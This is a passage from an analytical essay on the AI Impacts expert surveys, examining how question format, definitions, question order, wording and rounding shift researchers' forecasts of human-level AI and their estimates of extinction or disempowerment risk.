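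Citations and time in the field also made no significant difference to forecasts of HLMI. Each comparison used only about 200 people, split into four groups of between 36 and 65, so a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. Experience also doesn't measure how much someone has thought about the question. A first-year student may have thought more about what happens if machines outdo people at everything than a researcher who has spent twenty years improving speech recognition.

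## Dates that move with the wording of the question

The AI Impacts survey also includes two experiments that do not rely on what respondents say about their own preparation. In each, respondents were randomly assigned one of two versions of a question about human-level machines, and the dates they gave differed by decades between versions.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

Suppose a researcher has a definite forecast for HLMI: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 65, with the probability rising steadily between those points. In the fixed-probabilities format, she gives the number of years for each of those probabilities, so she answers 5, 25 and 65. In the fixed-years format, she gives the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the same forecast leads her to answer 20%, 40% and 65%.

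The furthest date offered was 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 years ahead for every other milestone. Grace and colleagues explain that this difference began as a mistake in an earlier wave of the survey, and that they kept it for consistency.

In the 2023 survey, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. The average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group and in 2057 for the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging both groups. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

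The question format a respondent happened to get made a 17-year difference to the expected HLMI date. That is more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. It is also more than the 11-year gap between respondents who had studied in Asia, who expected HLMI sooner, and the others.

These dates depend on fitted curves, but the effect is just as clear in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. Joining those three points with straight lines gives the implied probabilities for the years used in the other format.

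| Years after 2023 | Median probability typed by the fixed-years group | Probability implied by the fixed-probabilities group's medians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

The same thing happened with an ordinary job, so the vagueness of HLMI doesn't fully explain the difference. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier, compared with about half in the other group.

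The effect distorts comparisons between years less, as long as the format stays the same. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of fixed-probabilities respondents only, leaving out the most extreme answers at each end. The 50% year for HLMI had moved about 12 years closer, with a margin of error from 8 to 17 years. They also point out that even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the 37 years that both formats together gave in 2022. Researchers' answers did change between the two waves, but it is much harder to say what level they changed from or to.

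### Why the formats disagree

Since chance assigned people to the formats, the explanation has to lie in what the formats do to an answer.

One possible explanation is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their estimate. Respondents shown 10, 20 and 40 years may assume the survey team considers that range sensible and fit their answers to it. They may start with a low probability for 10 years, because that is soon, and then raise it in modest steps for the later years. This is more plausible than the simplest version of anchoring, in which people give a middling probability to the middle year. In that case the fixed-years group would have given about 50% for 20 years, matching the other group, but they gave 30%.

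The offered probabilities may also influence the answers. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that there is such a year. People could type "never", which AI Impacts counted as 100 million years, but hardly anyone did. The average answer in the 90% box was about 457,000 years, which is what four "nevers" among 875 respondents would produce. In the fixed-years format, respondents could easily express doubt that HLMI will ever arrive by typing a smaller percentage. Half of the respondents given this format put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 50% or less.

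The two formats may also bring different reasons to mind, as Zaller and Feldman's account would predict. People asked "How likely is this within 20 years?" may think of obstacles, while those asked "When will this be as likely as not?" may imagine the event and then look for a date. AI Impacts could test the anchoring explanation by showing some respondents 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 50 and 100. If respondents anchor on the years they are shown, the second group should give later dates.

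The format effect doesn't prove that people had no view, since a vague belief could fit both 2040 and 2057. But the headline date of 2047 partly reflects AI Impacts' decision to split the sample evenly between the formats. If the survey had used only one format, the same researchers' answers would have produced a headline date of 2040 or 2057.

### Impossible answers

Some respondents misunderstood the format. Anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043, so its probability can't be lower for the later date. In 2023, AI Impacts discarded 555 of 17,793 answers (about 3%) because the probabilities fell over time. These answers came from 206 of the 2,752 participants (about 7%), though another part of the same appendix gives the number as 196. In 2022, AI Impacts discarded 92 of 5,218 answers (just under 2%), from 38 of 711 participants.

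The 206 people who made these mistakes gave an average of 2.7 impossible answers each, out of the six or seven such questions that a typical respondent answered, which looks more like a misreading than a series of slips. They probably took "within 20 years" to mean "between 10 and 20 years from now". A person who reads it that way will divide 100% among the periods, perhaps as 60%, 30% and 10%. AI Impacts seems to have suspected this, since it also removed 117 answers that added up to 100% from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

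The filter catches this misreading only when a respondent's probabilities fall from one date to the next. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first decade, 20% in the second and 40% in the two decades after that. Her correct answers are the running totals, 10%, 30% and 70%. If she enters 10%, 20% and 40% instead, AI Impacts keeps her answers because they rise, and her forecast looks far later than it is. Such mistakes would make fixed-years dates later, which matches the observed difference, but nobody knows how common they are.

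Three different numbers typed at random come out in rising order only one time in six, so the filter would catch five in six random answers. It caught 3% of all answers, which suggests that at most about 4% were typed at random. That is very far from Converse's picture of people who answer by tossing a coin. But putting three numbers in the right order takes only a moment, so a respondent who typed 10, 25 and 50 years without thinking about AI would pass.

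Other answers also show signs of haste. When AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half the funding, half the researcher effort and so on, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood. Some respondents typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the box asked for a number of years, and AI Impacts corrected these answers. That mistake in filling out the form doesn't count against the belief behind the answer.

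### Every task or every occupation

The other experiment varied the event that respondents were asked to date. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, and no one was asked about both. The average probability curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

The difference is odd because the two events are nearly the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do "every task", as HLMI requires, they should be able to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should arrive a little sooner, because it leaves out tasks that nobody does for a living and requires only that "for any occupation, machines could be built". Both definitions include the same instructions about human advantages and feasibility.

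| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | Years until FAOL as a multiple of years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was more than sixty years in every wave up to 2023 and has since narrowed to 56, but it has grown in relative terms. In 2016 respondents thought FAOL was between two and three times as far away as HLMI, and by 2024 about four times as far. The 2016 FAOL date, 2138, comes from an appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

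A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, noted that different people answered the two questions and called the result "an extremely stark illustration of the framing effect". Another took the inconsistencies as a sign that respondents were not taking the survey seriously. Since no one answered both questions, no respondent contradicted themselves, but we can work out how many would have.

Adamczewski reports that, in the fixed-years format, respondents gave an average probability of 55% to HLMI within 40 years and 25% to FAOL within 50 years. A respondent who reads both definitions literally should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, especially with ten extra years. One person's probability for HLMI can exceed their probability for FAOL by at most 100 percentage points, so for the averages to differ by 30 points, at least 30% of respondents would have to give HLMI the higher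 probability. The real share is probably much higher, since few people would answer 100% for HLMI and 0% for FAOL. So either a large part of the sample would give inconsistent answers if asked both questions, or many people do not read them as two descriptions of one event.

### Could the questions really mean different things?

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who dated FAOL could allow for a world war or an economic collapse, which might reasonably lead them to give a later date. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For disruption alone to lower the probability from 55% to 25%, the average respondent would have to believe that a disruption bad enough to prevent full automation is more likely than not within about 50 years. Some researchers may believe this, but it would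 be surprising if it were the typical view, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

Respondents may also think that an occupation is more than the tasks it contains. A surgeon has to choose the operation, answer for the result and deal with the unexpected, so a respondent might imagine a machine that beats her at every listed task but still can't do her job. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that participants may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. "Full automation of labor" also sounds like a change in the whole economy, which may lead people to add years for adoption despite the instruction not to.

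Respondents may have understood the questions differently from what the definitions say, and people who answered that way could still have quite firm beliefs. But anyone who quotes 2047 as the date by which machines will do everything better than human workers is using the definition, and the FAOL answers suggest that many respondents would not stand by that claim if someone spelled out what it implied for surgeons.

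### The questions that came before

FAOL respondents also answered preliminary questions that HLMI respondents did not. AI Impacts first asked them when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate when that would happen. It asked about all occupations last.

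This could well produce a question-order effect, in which earlier questions change the answers to later ones, as the question about American reporters did in the Cold War survey. Someone who has just named the job she expects to be automated last, and dated its automation to 2100, can hardly give an earlier date for the automation of every job. Someone asked about "every task" without first naming such a job might think of a typical task. The jobs people named as the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. AI researchers seem to find it hardest to imagine machines doing work like their own.

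The changes between waves fit this explanation. Among fixed-probabilities respondents, the 50% date for truck drivers hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, and the date for surgeons moved about 6 years closer. The date for the last occupation moved by about 32 years, and the date for FAOL by about 38. The last two dates seem to move together, as we would expect if people base their FAOL date on the job they have just named.

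Naming the last job can't be the only cause, though, because respondents had already given late dates for specific occupations before they reached that question. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 milestones, "surgeon" and "AI researcher" both have a later 50% date than HLMI, even though machines that did every task better than human workers would already have overtaken surgeons. Asking about a specific, difficult job seems to be enough to produce a later date than asking about everything at once, probably because a broad phrase like "every task" does not remind people of the hardest tasks.

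If that is right, the FAOL answers draw on more relevant considerations than the HLMI answers, and in this limited sense they are more considered. But 2116 is not necessarily the better forecast, because a respondent who has spent two minutes thinking about the hardest jobs may give them too much weight, as Wilson's experiments in which people spelled out their reasons would suggest.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the preceding questions, because the two always changed together. To separate them, AI Impacts could ask some people about FAOL without first asking about the occupations, and others about HLMI after a list of difficult tasks. If the FAOL date without the occupations came out near 2047, question order would explain most of the gap. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, and according to Portfolio, the explanation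 was still unclear in the report on the 2024 wave.

### Which date gets quoted

Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both. When AI Impacts announced its 2022 results, it admitted that its headline date was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the 2047 date among its key findings and mentions the "full automation" question under the limitations of surveys.

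Someone who wanted to make human-level AI seem remote could just as easily quote 2116, from the same survey, the same month and the same kind of researcher. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and would merge them into a single estimate. He concedes that purists might prefer to say that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". That seems a fair description of the answers, although people who are unsure of the date can still have a stable opinion about, for example, whether human-level AI will arrive this decade.

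### A third estimate from the respondents' own fields

AI Impacts also estimated a date indirectly. It asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how many years, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked on speech recognition for 5 years and thinks the field covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

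Asking researchers about their own subfields has an advantage, since they judge something they know well and don't have to imagine a world in which machines do everything. But Grace and colleagues warn that there is no clear relation between the date at which a typical subfield reaches human level and the date of HLMI, when machines can do every task. HLMI requires even the slowest necessary subfield to reach human level, so half the subfields could get there in 19 years and HLMI could still be 80 years away. Grace and colleagues also note that most respondents said progress had sped up during their careers, so a projection at constant speed is probably too long.

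The result also depends heavily on a rough estimate of how much of the distance the field has covered. A respondent with the median 5 years in her area gets a projection of 15 more years if she answers 25%, 20 if she answers 20%, and 45 if she answers 10%. Few people could defend one of these percentages over another. A sample of mostly early-career researchers who choose ordinary-looking fractions will tend to produce projections of a couple of decades whatever the state of AI. The calculation is also slightly ambiguous. The formula in the appendix divides the years worked by the fraction covered, which gives the time from the start of the person's work, and it is unclear from the appendix whether the 19 years excludes the years already past.

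So the agreement between 19 and 24 years is only weak evidence. Projections of 3 or 150 years would have been more worrying.

### The same people three years later

The comparisons so far are between different people, but a considered belief should also be stable in one person. There is very little evidence on this. The main source is the 2019 survey that recontacted 49 respondents from 2016. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers the survey contacted for the first time gave 2060.

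The change was not statistically significant, but with only 49 people, the shift could reflect either chance or substantial changes of mind. Stock answers might explain some of it. A person who always says "about 45 years" will give a date three years later if she is asked again three years later, but that accounts for only 3 of the 14 years. A combined date can also hide individual changes, as the totals did in Converse's interviews.

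The two surveys were also three years apart, which is a long time in AI. GPT-2 came out between them, and a researcher who changed her date in 2019 may have had good reasons. To find out how much of an answer is noise, researchers would need to survey the same people again within a few weeks, before much had happened in the field, and give each of them the format or definition they had not seen the first time. A respondent with a firm forecast would give two sets of numbers that lie on roughly the same curve. If a respondent gave 2040 in March and 2100 in April because the second form asked her about surgeons first, her answers would show how much one person's forecast depends on the way the question is asked, which an average of several thousand answers cannot show.

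## Questions about extinction and disempowerment

When two versions of a question about dates get different answers, it is usually hard to say which answer is wrong. Inconsistency is easier to identify in the questions about catastrophe, because two of them cover special cases of the risk in a third. A consistent respondent can't give either special case a higher probability than the broader risk.

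### The four questions

AI Impacts asked two questions about catastrophe. In the first, it asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The second came at the end of the questionnaire, and the software picked one of three versions at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time allowed:

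- In the general wording, "future AI advances" cause the catastrophe, at any time.
- In the loss-of-control wording, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again at any time.
- In the hundred-year wording, "future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years".

The general wording covers both extinction caused by people losing control of an advanced AI and extinction caused by a terrorist group using a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus. The loss-of-control wording covers only the first, and the hundred-year wording leaves out anything that happens after 2123. A coherent respondent would therefore never rate either of the narrower wordings above the general one, and a randomly chosen group of coherent respondents shouldn't either, except by chance.

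| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year wording | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

In their text, Grace and colleagues say the shares for the three wordings are of people who answered "greater than" 10%, but their chart labels the same figures "10% or higher". Only the chart's label fits the medians. If 51% of the loss-of-control group had answered more than 10%, that group's median would also be more than 10%, which it is not.

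### A part rated above the whole

The apparent contradiction between the two wordings looks much less serious in the shares than in the medians. The loss-of-control wording describes a special case of the general one, yet its median is twice as high. Its share is only 4 points higher, and the two groups are samples, so some gap would appear even if the wording had no effect.

The usual yardstick is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the result everyone would have given. For a difference between two shares it is

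√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 points. The excess is 1.7 standard errors. If the two wordings really drew the same answers, chance would put the special case this far ahead in about one survey in twenty. The published shares are also whole numbers, so the true excess in the data could be anything from 3 to 5 points. It may well be noise.

The two groups answered almost alike, but the median doubled because the share of people who answered 10% or more was just under half with the general wording and just over half with the loss-of-control wording. The middle answer was a round number in both groups, 5% in the first and 10% in the second. About 621 of the 1,321 people who saw the general wording answered 10% or more, and another 40 such answers would have raised the median to 10%. In the loss-of-control group, the median would have been 5% if about seven people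 had answered 5% instead of 10%. Anyone who sees the two medians side by side will probably think the second group was twice as worried.

The noise explanation has a weakness, though. If respondents were coherent, the share answering 10% or more under the loss-of-control wording could at most equal the share under the broader wording, and the two would be equal only if respondents thought that nearly all of the risk comes from losing control. Other answers in the survey suggest that they don't think so. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and that scenario drew extreme concern more often than a powerful AI whose goals are "not set right". If coherent respondents should have been even 2 percentage points less likely to answer 10% or more under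 the loss-of-control wording, the actual result is about 2.5 standard errors from the expected one. The inference from concern to extinction risk is loose, because a scenario can deserve concern without threatening everyone's life.

The hundred-year wording lowers the share answering 10% or more by 6 points, about 2.5 standard errors, so respondents probably took the limit into account. A small drop makes sense for someone who expects HLMI around 2047, since most of the danger would then fall within the century, but less sense for someone who expects full automation of labor in 2116, who should put a good part of the danger beyond the limit. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away.

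### The 2022 and 2024 waves

The 2022 wave did not include the hundred-year wording. Only 149 people saw the general wording and only 162 saw the loss-of-control wording. The medians were again 5% and 10%, respectively.

This repetition is weaker support than it seems, because with groups of that size the standard error of the difference between the shares is almost 6 points. If half of all researchers would answer 10% or more to either wording, each group's median would be about equally likely to be 5% or 10%, and the observed pattern would occur about a quarter of the time. Still, the difference is in the same direction in both waves, and together they make a small real excess somewhat more likely than not.

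Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general wording rose from 5% to 10% in 2024, which can be misread in the same way as the two medians of 2023. The median could double if only three more people in every hundred answered 10% or more. If about half of the 1,580 respondents saw the general wording, as in 2023, that rise would be only 1.3 standard errors. The share answering 10% or more may have risen by much more, but the median doesn't show by how much.

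Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the December 2024 answers were 1% or lower, the median was 10%, and a quarter were 25% or higher. He doesn't say which wording these figures belong to. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The disagreement between researchers is far larger than any difference between the wordings.

### Two answers from the same person

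Comparing random groups can miss incoherent answers when coherent ones offset them. Suppose that, out of 100 researchers, 20 would say 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general wording, which is incoherent. Another 20 would say 5% for loss of control and 10% for the general wording, which is coherent, and the remaining 60 would give the same answer to both. The same share would answer 10% or more to each question, so the comparison would show no incoherence, although a fifth of the researchers would contradict themselves if they saw both questions. If the 4-point excess is real, at least 4 researchers in every 100 would contradict themselves in this way.

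No respondent answered more than one of the three wordings. But nearly everyone who answered one had also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, so the survey contains two related answers from each of those people.

A respondent's probability for extinction or similar disempowerment should generally be no higher than their probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, which include extinction and anything comparably bad. The "extremely bad" question also assumed that HLMI exists, which ought to raise the danger. Yet the mean probability was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for the general wording of the extinction question, and the shares answering 10% or more were 38% and 47%. That 9-point gap is more than five standard errors, too large to be chance. Because the people who saw the general wording were a random half of the sample, at least 9 in every 100 of them must have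 given 10% or more to extinction or similar disempowerment after giving less than 10% to all extremely bad outcomes combined.

Some of these respondents may not have contradicted themselves. A respondent might give the general wording a higher number out of fear that an AI far short of HLMI could help somebody kill everyone. Another might expect humans to lose power permanently and not mind very much. The same LessWrong reader first suggested this explanation, that some people think severe disempowerment is good, then realized that the discussion was about a different comparison. The explanation fits this comparison better.

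Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers on extremely bad outcomes were "somewhat lower", but they call the two sets of answers close and compare only the totals. Neither their paper nor Grace's account of the method compares each respondent's two answers to see how many people raised their number, lowered it or gave the same one twice. This would be one of the easiest ways to test whether the answers reflect considered beliefs, since the data already exist.

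### Why a more detailed danger can seem likelier

People sometimes rate a special case as more likely than the general case, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In their most famous example, Linda is a bright and outspoken woman who was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

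Another of their experiments is closer to the AI case. One group estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood with the same death toll. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake. Naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture, even though it excludes disasters with any other cause. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" might also make extinction easier to picture.

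Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a more general account, support theory. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description gets some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it feels, and the stated probability of A against its alternative B is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People tend to judge an event more likely when someone spells out what it includes, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking. In one of their studies, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. The three categories cover the same deaths, but listing them makes people think more about specific causes than the phrase "natural causes" does.

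Suppose a researcher answers three survey questions with the same evidence about AI. When she reads the general wording, she feels 2 units of support for a catastrophe and 18 for everything else, so she answers 2 / 20, or 10%. If the loss-of-control wording reminds her of a mechanism she had overlooked, the support for catastrophe might rise to 3, and she would answer 3 / 21, about 14%. The question on the long-run effects of HLMI lists the other outcomes separately, as "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad". That might raise the support for everything else to 30, and she would then give extremely bad outcomes 2 / 32, about 6%.

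Support theory therefore accounts for both anomalies, the small excess for loss of control and the much clearer shortfall for extremely bad outcomes. But because the amounts of support are adjustable, the theory can fit many patterns after the fact. A proper test would be to ask one random group for the general probability of catastrophe and another for separate probabilities of catastrophe through loss of control, deliberate misuse, war and any other route. If the second group's figures added up to much more than the first group's, that would indicate unpacking.

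The effect should be weaker in people with considered beliefs. A researcher who has already thought through how AI might end humanity, and why it might not, has done the unpacking herself, so a few extra words in the question won't remind her of much. This is another reason to check whether the wording had less effect on respondents who said they had thought a lot about the subject.

### What counts as disempowerment

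The probabilities are also hard to interpret because all three wordings join two outcomes with "or". Extinction is fairly clear. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean several things:

- A few thousand survivors live in ruins, with no prospect of rebuilding.
- Everyone is healthy and comfortable, but machines make all important decisions and nobody can take them back.
- People gradually and willingly hand over power because the machines govern better.

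Most readers would count the first future. They might disagree about the others, because applying the word "similarly" means judging whether a loss of power is as bad as death. Two respondents who both think the second future is quite likely and extinction almost impossible could honestly answer 60% if they count that future and 1% if they don't.

Grace says the team chose the broader outcome on purpose because it was interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity. She lists as one of the survey's most serious limitations that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents named other risks when they could write freely, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She also thinks "extinction" may bring to mind different causes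 than "disempowerment", so shortening the phrase can mislead more than one would expect.

The press shortened extinction or disempowerment to extinction alone. Gizmodo, for example, wrote of AI that would "wipe out humanity". The distinction matters more in the 2026 debate, because some prominent people mean only extinction. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on "literally everyone on the planet dying". It also reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the survey's 10%, which is for a different event over a different period.

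Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would show how respondents divide the probability between them. But support theory predicts that the two numbers would add up to more than the single number people give now.

The question also doesn't say what respondents should assume about governments. A commenter on Hanania's article suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Such a forecaster might say 2% because she thinks the danger is so great that someone will stop it. The organizers of the Harvard event, whose audience gave much higher answers, added the word "unimpeded" to their version, so *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured something closer to the danger if nobody intervenes. The AI Impacts wording measures the danger given whatever interventions each respondent expects. Both questions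 are sensible, but a reader who takes a low answer to the AI Impacts question as a reason not to regulate is relying on a forecast that may already assume regulation.

### Robust answers or indifferent ones

AI Impacts reported the 2023 answers to four questions as a single finding, that the median respondent gave extinction or something similar a probability of 5% or more, and that between a third and a half of respondents gave it 10% or more. Grace calls this finding "robust across question variants". She also argues that if one group puts the risk within a hundred years at 5% or more, and another puts the risk from loss of control at 5% or more, then researchers in general must think the total risk is at least 5%, since both are special cases of it.

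This argument works for finding a minimum, since neither narrower wording could lower the estimate of the total, and the general wording had a median of 5% anyway. It is weaker as evidence of robustness. Answers should stay the same when a change of wording shouldn't matter, such as when a survey replaces a word with a synonym. But adding a time limit or a specific cause should change the answers of people who see later dates or other causes as real possibilities. If those people give the same number whichever wording they see, they probably weren't paying attention to the details.

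Respondents may give a number that feels safe, such as 5% or 10%, to any question about AI and the end of humanity, regardless of its wording. If so, the medians would be similar across wordings and survey waves.

The results don't fit either reading perfectly. Respondents can't have ignored the wording entirely, because 51% answered 10% or more to the loss-of-control wording and 41% did so to the hundred-year wording, a gap of about 3.7 standard errors. Neither question is a special case of the other, so the gap is consistent with the rules of probability, but it does mean that many people were reading beyond the word "extinction". The wording affected answers far less here than in the questions about dates, where it moved them by decades. That could mean that views on catastrophe are firmer than views on timing, or equally that people are willing to type a narrower set of numbers. Changing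 the number format, from percentages to odds of one in some large number, has moved other people's answers much further.

A shorter time limit would help to distinguish considered estimates from stock answers. If AI Impacts asked a random group about extinction or similar disempowerment within the next five years, nearly everyone who had thought about the timing would give a much lower answer than they gave for a century. A median that stayed at 5% would be strong evidence of a stock answer.

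## Round numbers, fifty-fifty answers and very small probabilities

Respondents who have understood a question and reached a judgment still have to express it as a number. Often the judgment is only a feeling, such as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Most people round, and some enter 50 the way they would say "fifty-fifty" in conversation. Few people have any practice with probabilities far below 1%, although many may think the probability of human extinction is that low.

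### How round the answers are

Answers to the AI Impacts survey often pile up on round numbers, a pattern called heaping. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" effects of HLMI a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. About a fifth of the sample therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and very likely nearly all of them typed 5. Grace and colleagues also report the median probability of each of the five long-run effects for seven overlapping groups, such as respondents in industry and respondents from Asia. Of those 35 medians, 32 are multiples of five, compared with the seven or so we would expect if people had spread their answers evenly over the whole numbers. Each respondent's five probabilities had to add up to 100%, which probably encouraged rounding, since fives and tens are easier to add.

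Zero is another common answer, and 36% of respondents gave it as the probability of the extremely good outcome, the extremely bad outcome, or both.

A median is hard to move when many respondents give that same number. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave 10% or more. Nearly 12 more in every 100 could have done so without moving the median. This may help explain why some medians in the survey are so constant. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty.

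Rounding is not a sign of carelessness. Someone who says that a drive takes forty minutes may know the road very well. But rounding matters more for small probabilities. Turning 43% into 45% is harmless, while rounding to the nearest five turns 2% into 0%, and an answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold range.

### Working out how much a person rounds

The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a way to estimate how coarsely each person rounds. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey that asks older people for many probabilities, such as their chance of living to 75. A single answer of 50% could be rounded to the nearest 1, 10 or 50, so they infer each person's rounding habit from all of that person's answers. Someone who answers 37% to any question is evidently willing to answer to the nearest 1%. Someone who only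 ever answers 0, 50 or 100 probably means something like "no", "maybe" or "yes". Manski and Molinari then replace each answer with the range of values that would round to it.

Here is how this would work for four imaginary respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

| Respondent | Some of her other answers | Rounds to the nearest | Answer on extinction | What it could stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
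| A | 3, 12, 40, 65, 88 | 1 | 10% | 9.5% to 10.5% |
| B | 5, 15, 40, 65, 90 | 5 | 10% | 7.5% to 12.5% |
| C | 10, 20, 40, 70, 90 | 10 | 10% | 5% to 15% |
| D | 0, 50, 50, 100, 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% to 75% |

The arithmetic mean of the four extinction answers is 20%. If we treat each answer as a range, the mean could be anywhere from 11.75% to 28.25%, and respondent D's range accounts for three quarters of that width.

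The method would suit the fixed-years half of the AI Impacts sample best, because those respondents typed about 21 probabilities each. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format mostly gave numbers of years, and only about six probabilities, five of which had to add up to 100.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that a person rounds in much the same way throughout a survey. A roboticist might give 35% for a laundry-folding machine after some thought, then 10% for extinction because she has no more precise estimate. Because of the 35%, the method would treat her 10% as much more exact than it is. It also assumes that she rounded a more exact figure, but a person answering offhand may never have had one.

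### When 50% means "I don't know"

Survey researchers often see answers like Respondent D's. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin noticed that people answer 50% much more often than neighboring numbers, even about events that are clearly rare. They suspected that many of these people were using "fifty-fifty" conversationally, to mean roughly "who knows?"

To test whether people answer 50% when they are unsure, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues had some people come up with a number on their own and others pick a point on a scale that displayed the numbers. Someone who thinks the chances are even should answer 50% either way, but 50% was less common on the scale. They also found more 50% answers among children and among adults with less education or less skill with numbers. The Health and Retirement Study later began asking some of the people who answered 50%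 whether they thought the two outcomes equally likely or were just unsure, and many said they were unsure.

Such answers do little harm when the other answers average about 50% anyway. For a rare event, they inflate the mean. If a share s of respondents type 50 to mean "I don't know", and the others have a mean of m percent, the published mean is

50s + m(1 − s).

If one respondent in ten answers 50% for lack of an opinion and the rest average 5%, the overall mean is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5%, almost twice the mean of those with an opinion. The median would usually stay the same. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for the general extinction wording was 16.2%. If a tenth of those respondents had answered 50% for this reason, the mean of the rest would be (16.2 − 5) / 0.9, or about 12.4%.

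Fifty-fifty answers might also partly explain why the same survey's mean for extinction or similar disempowerment was, oddly, so much higher than its 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes. The extinction question has a single empty box, and 50 is an easy answer for someone with no idea. The other question has five boxes that must add up to 100, so someone with no idea is more likely to put 20 in each. This can't be the full explanation, because the share of respondents who gave 10% or more also differed between the two questions, and both 50% and 20% are above that threshold.

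AI researchers work with probabilities and are probably less prone than the general public to answering 50 percent when they mean "I don't know." AI Impacts could find out by asking everyone who types 50 one follow-up question, whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure.

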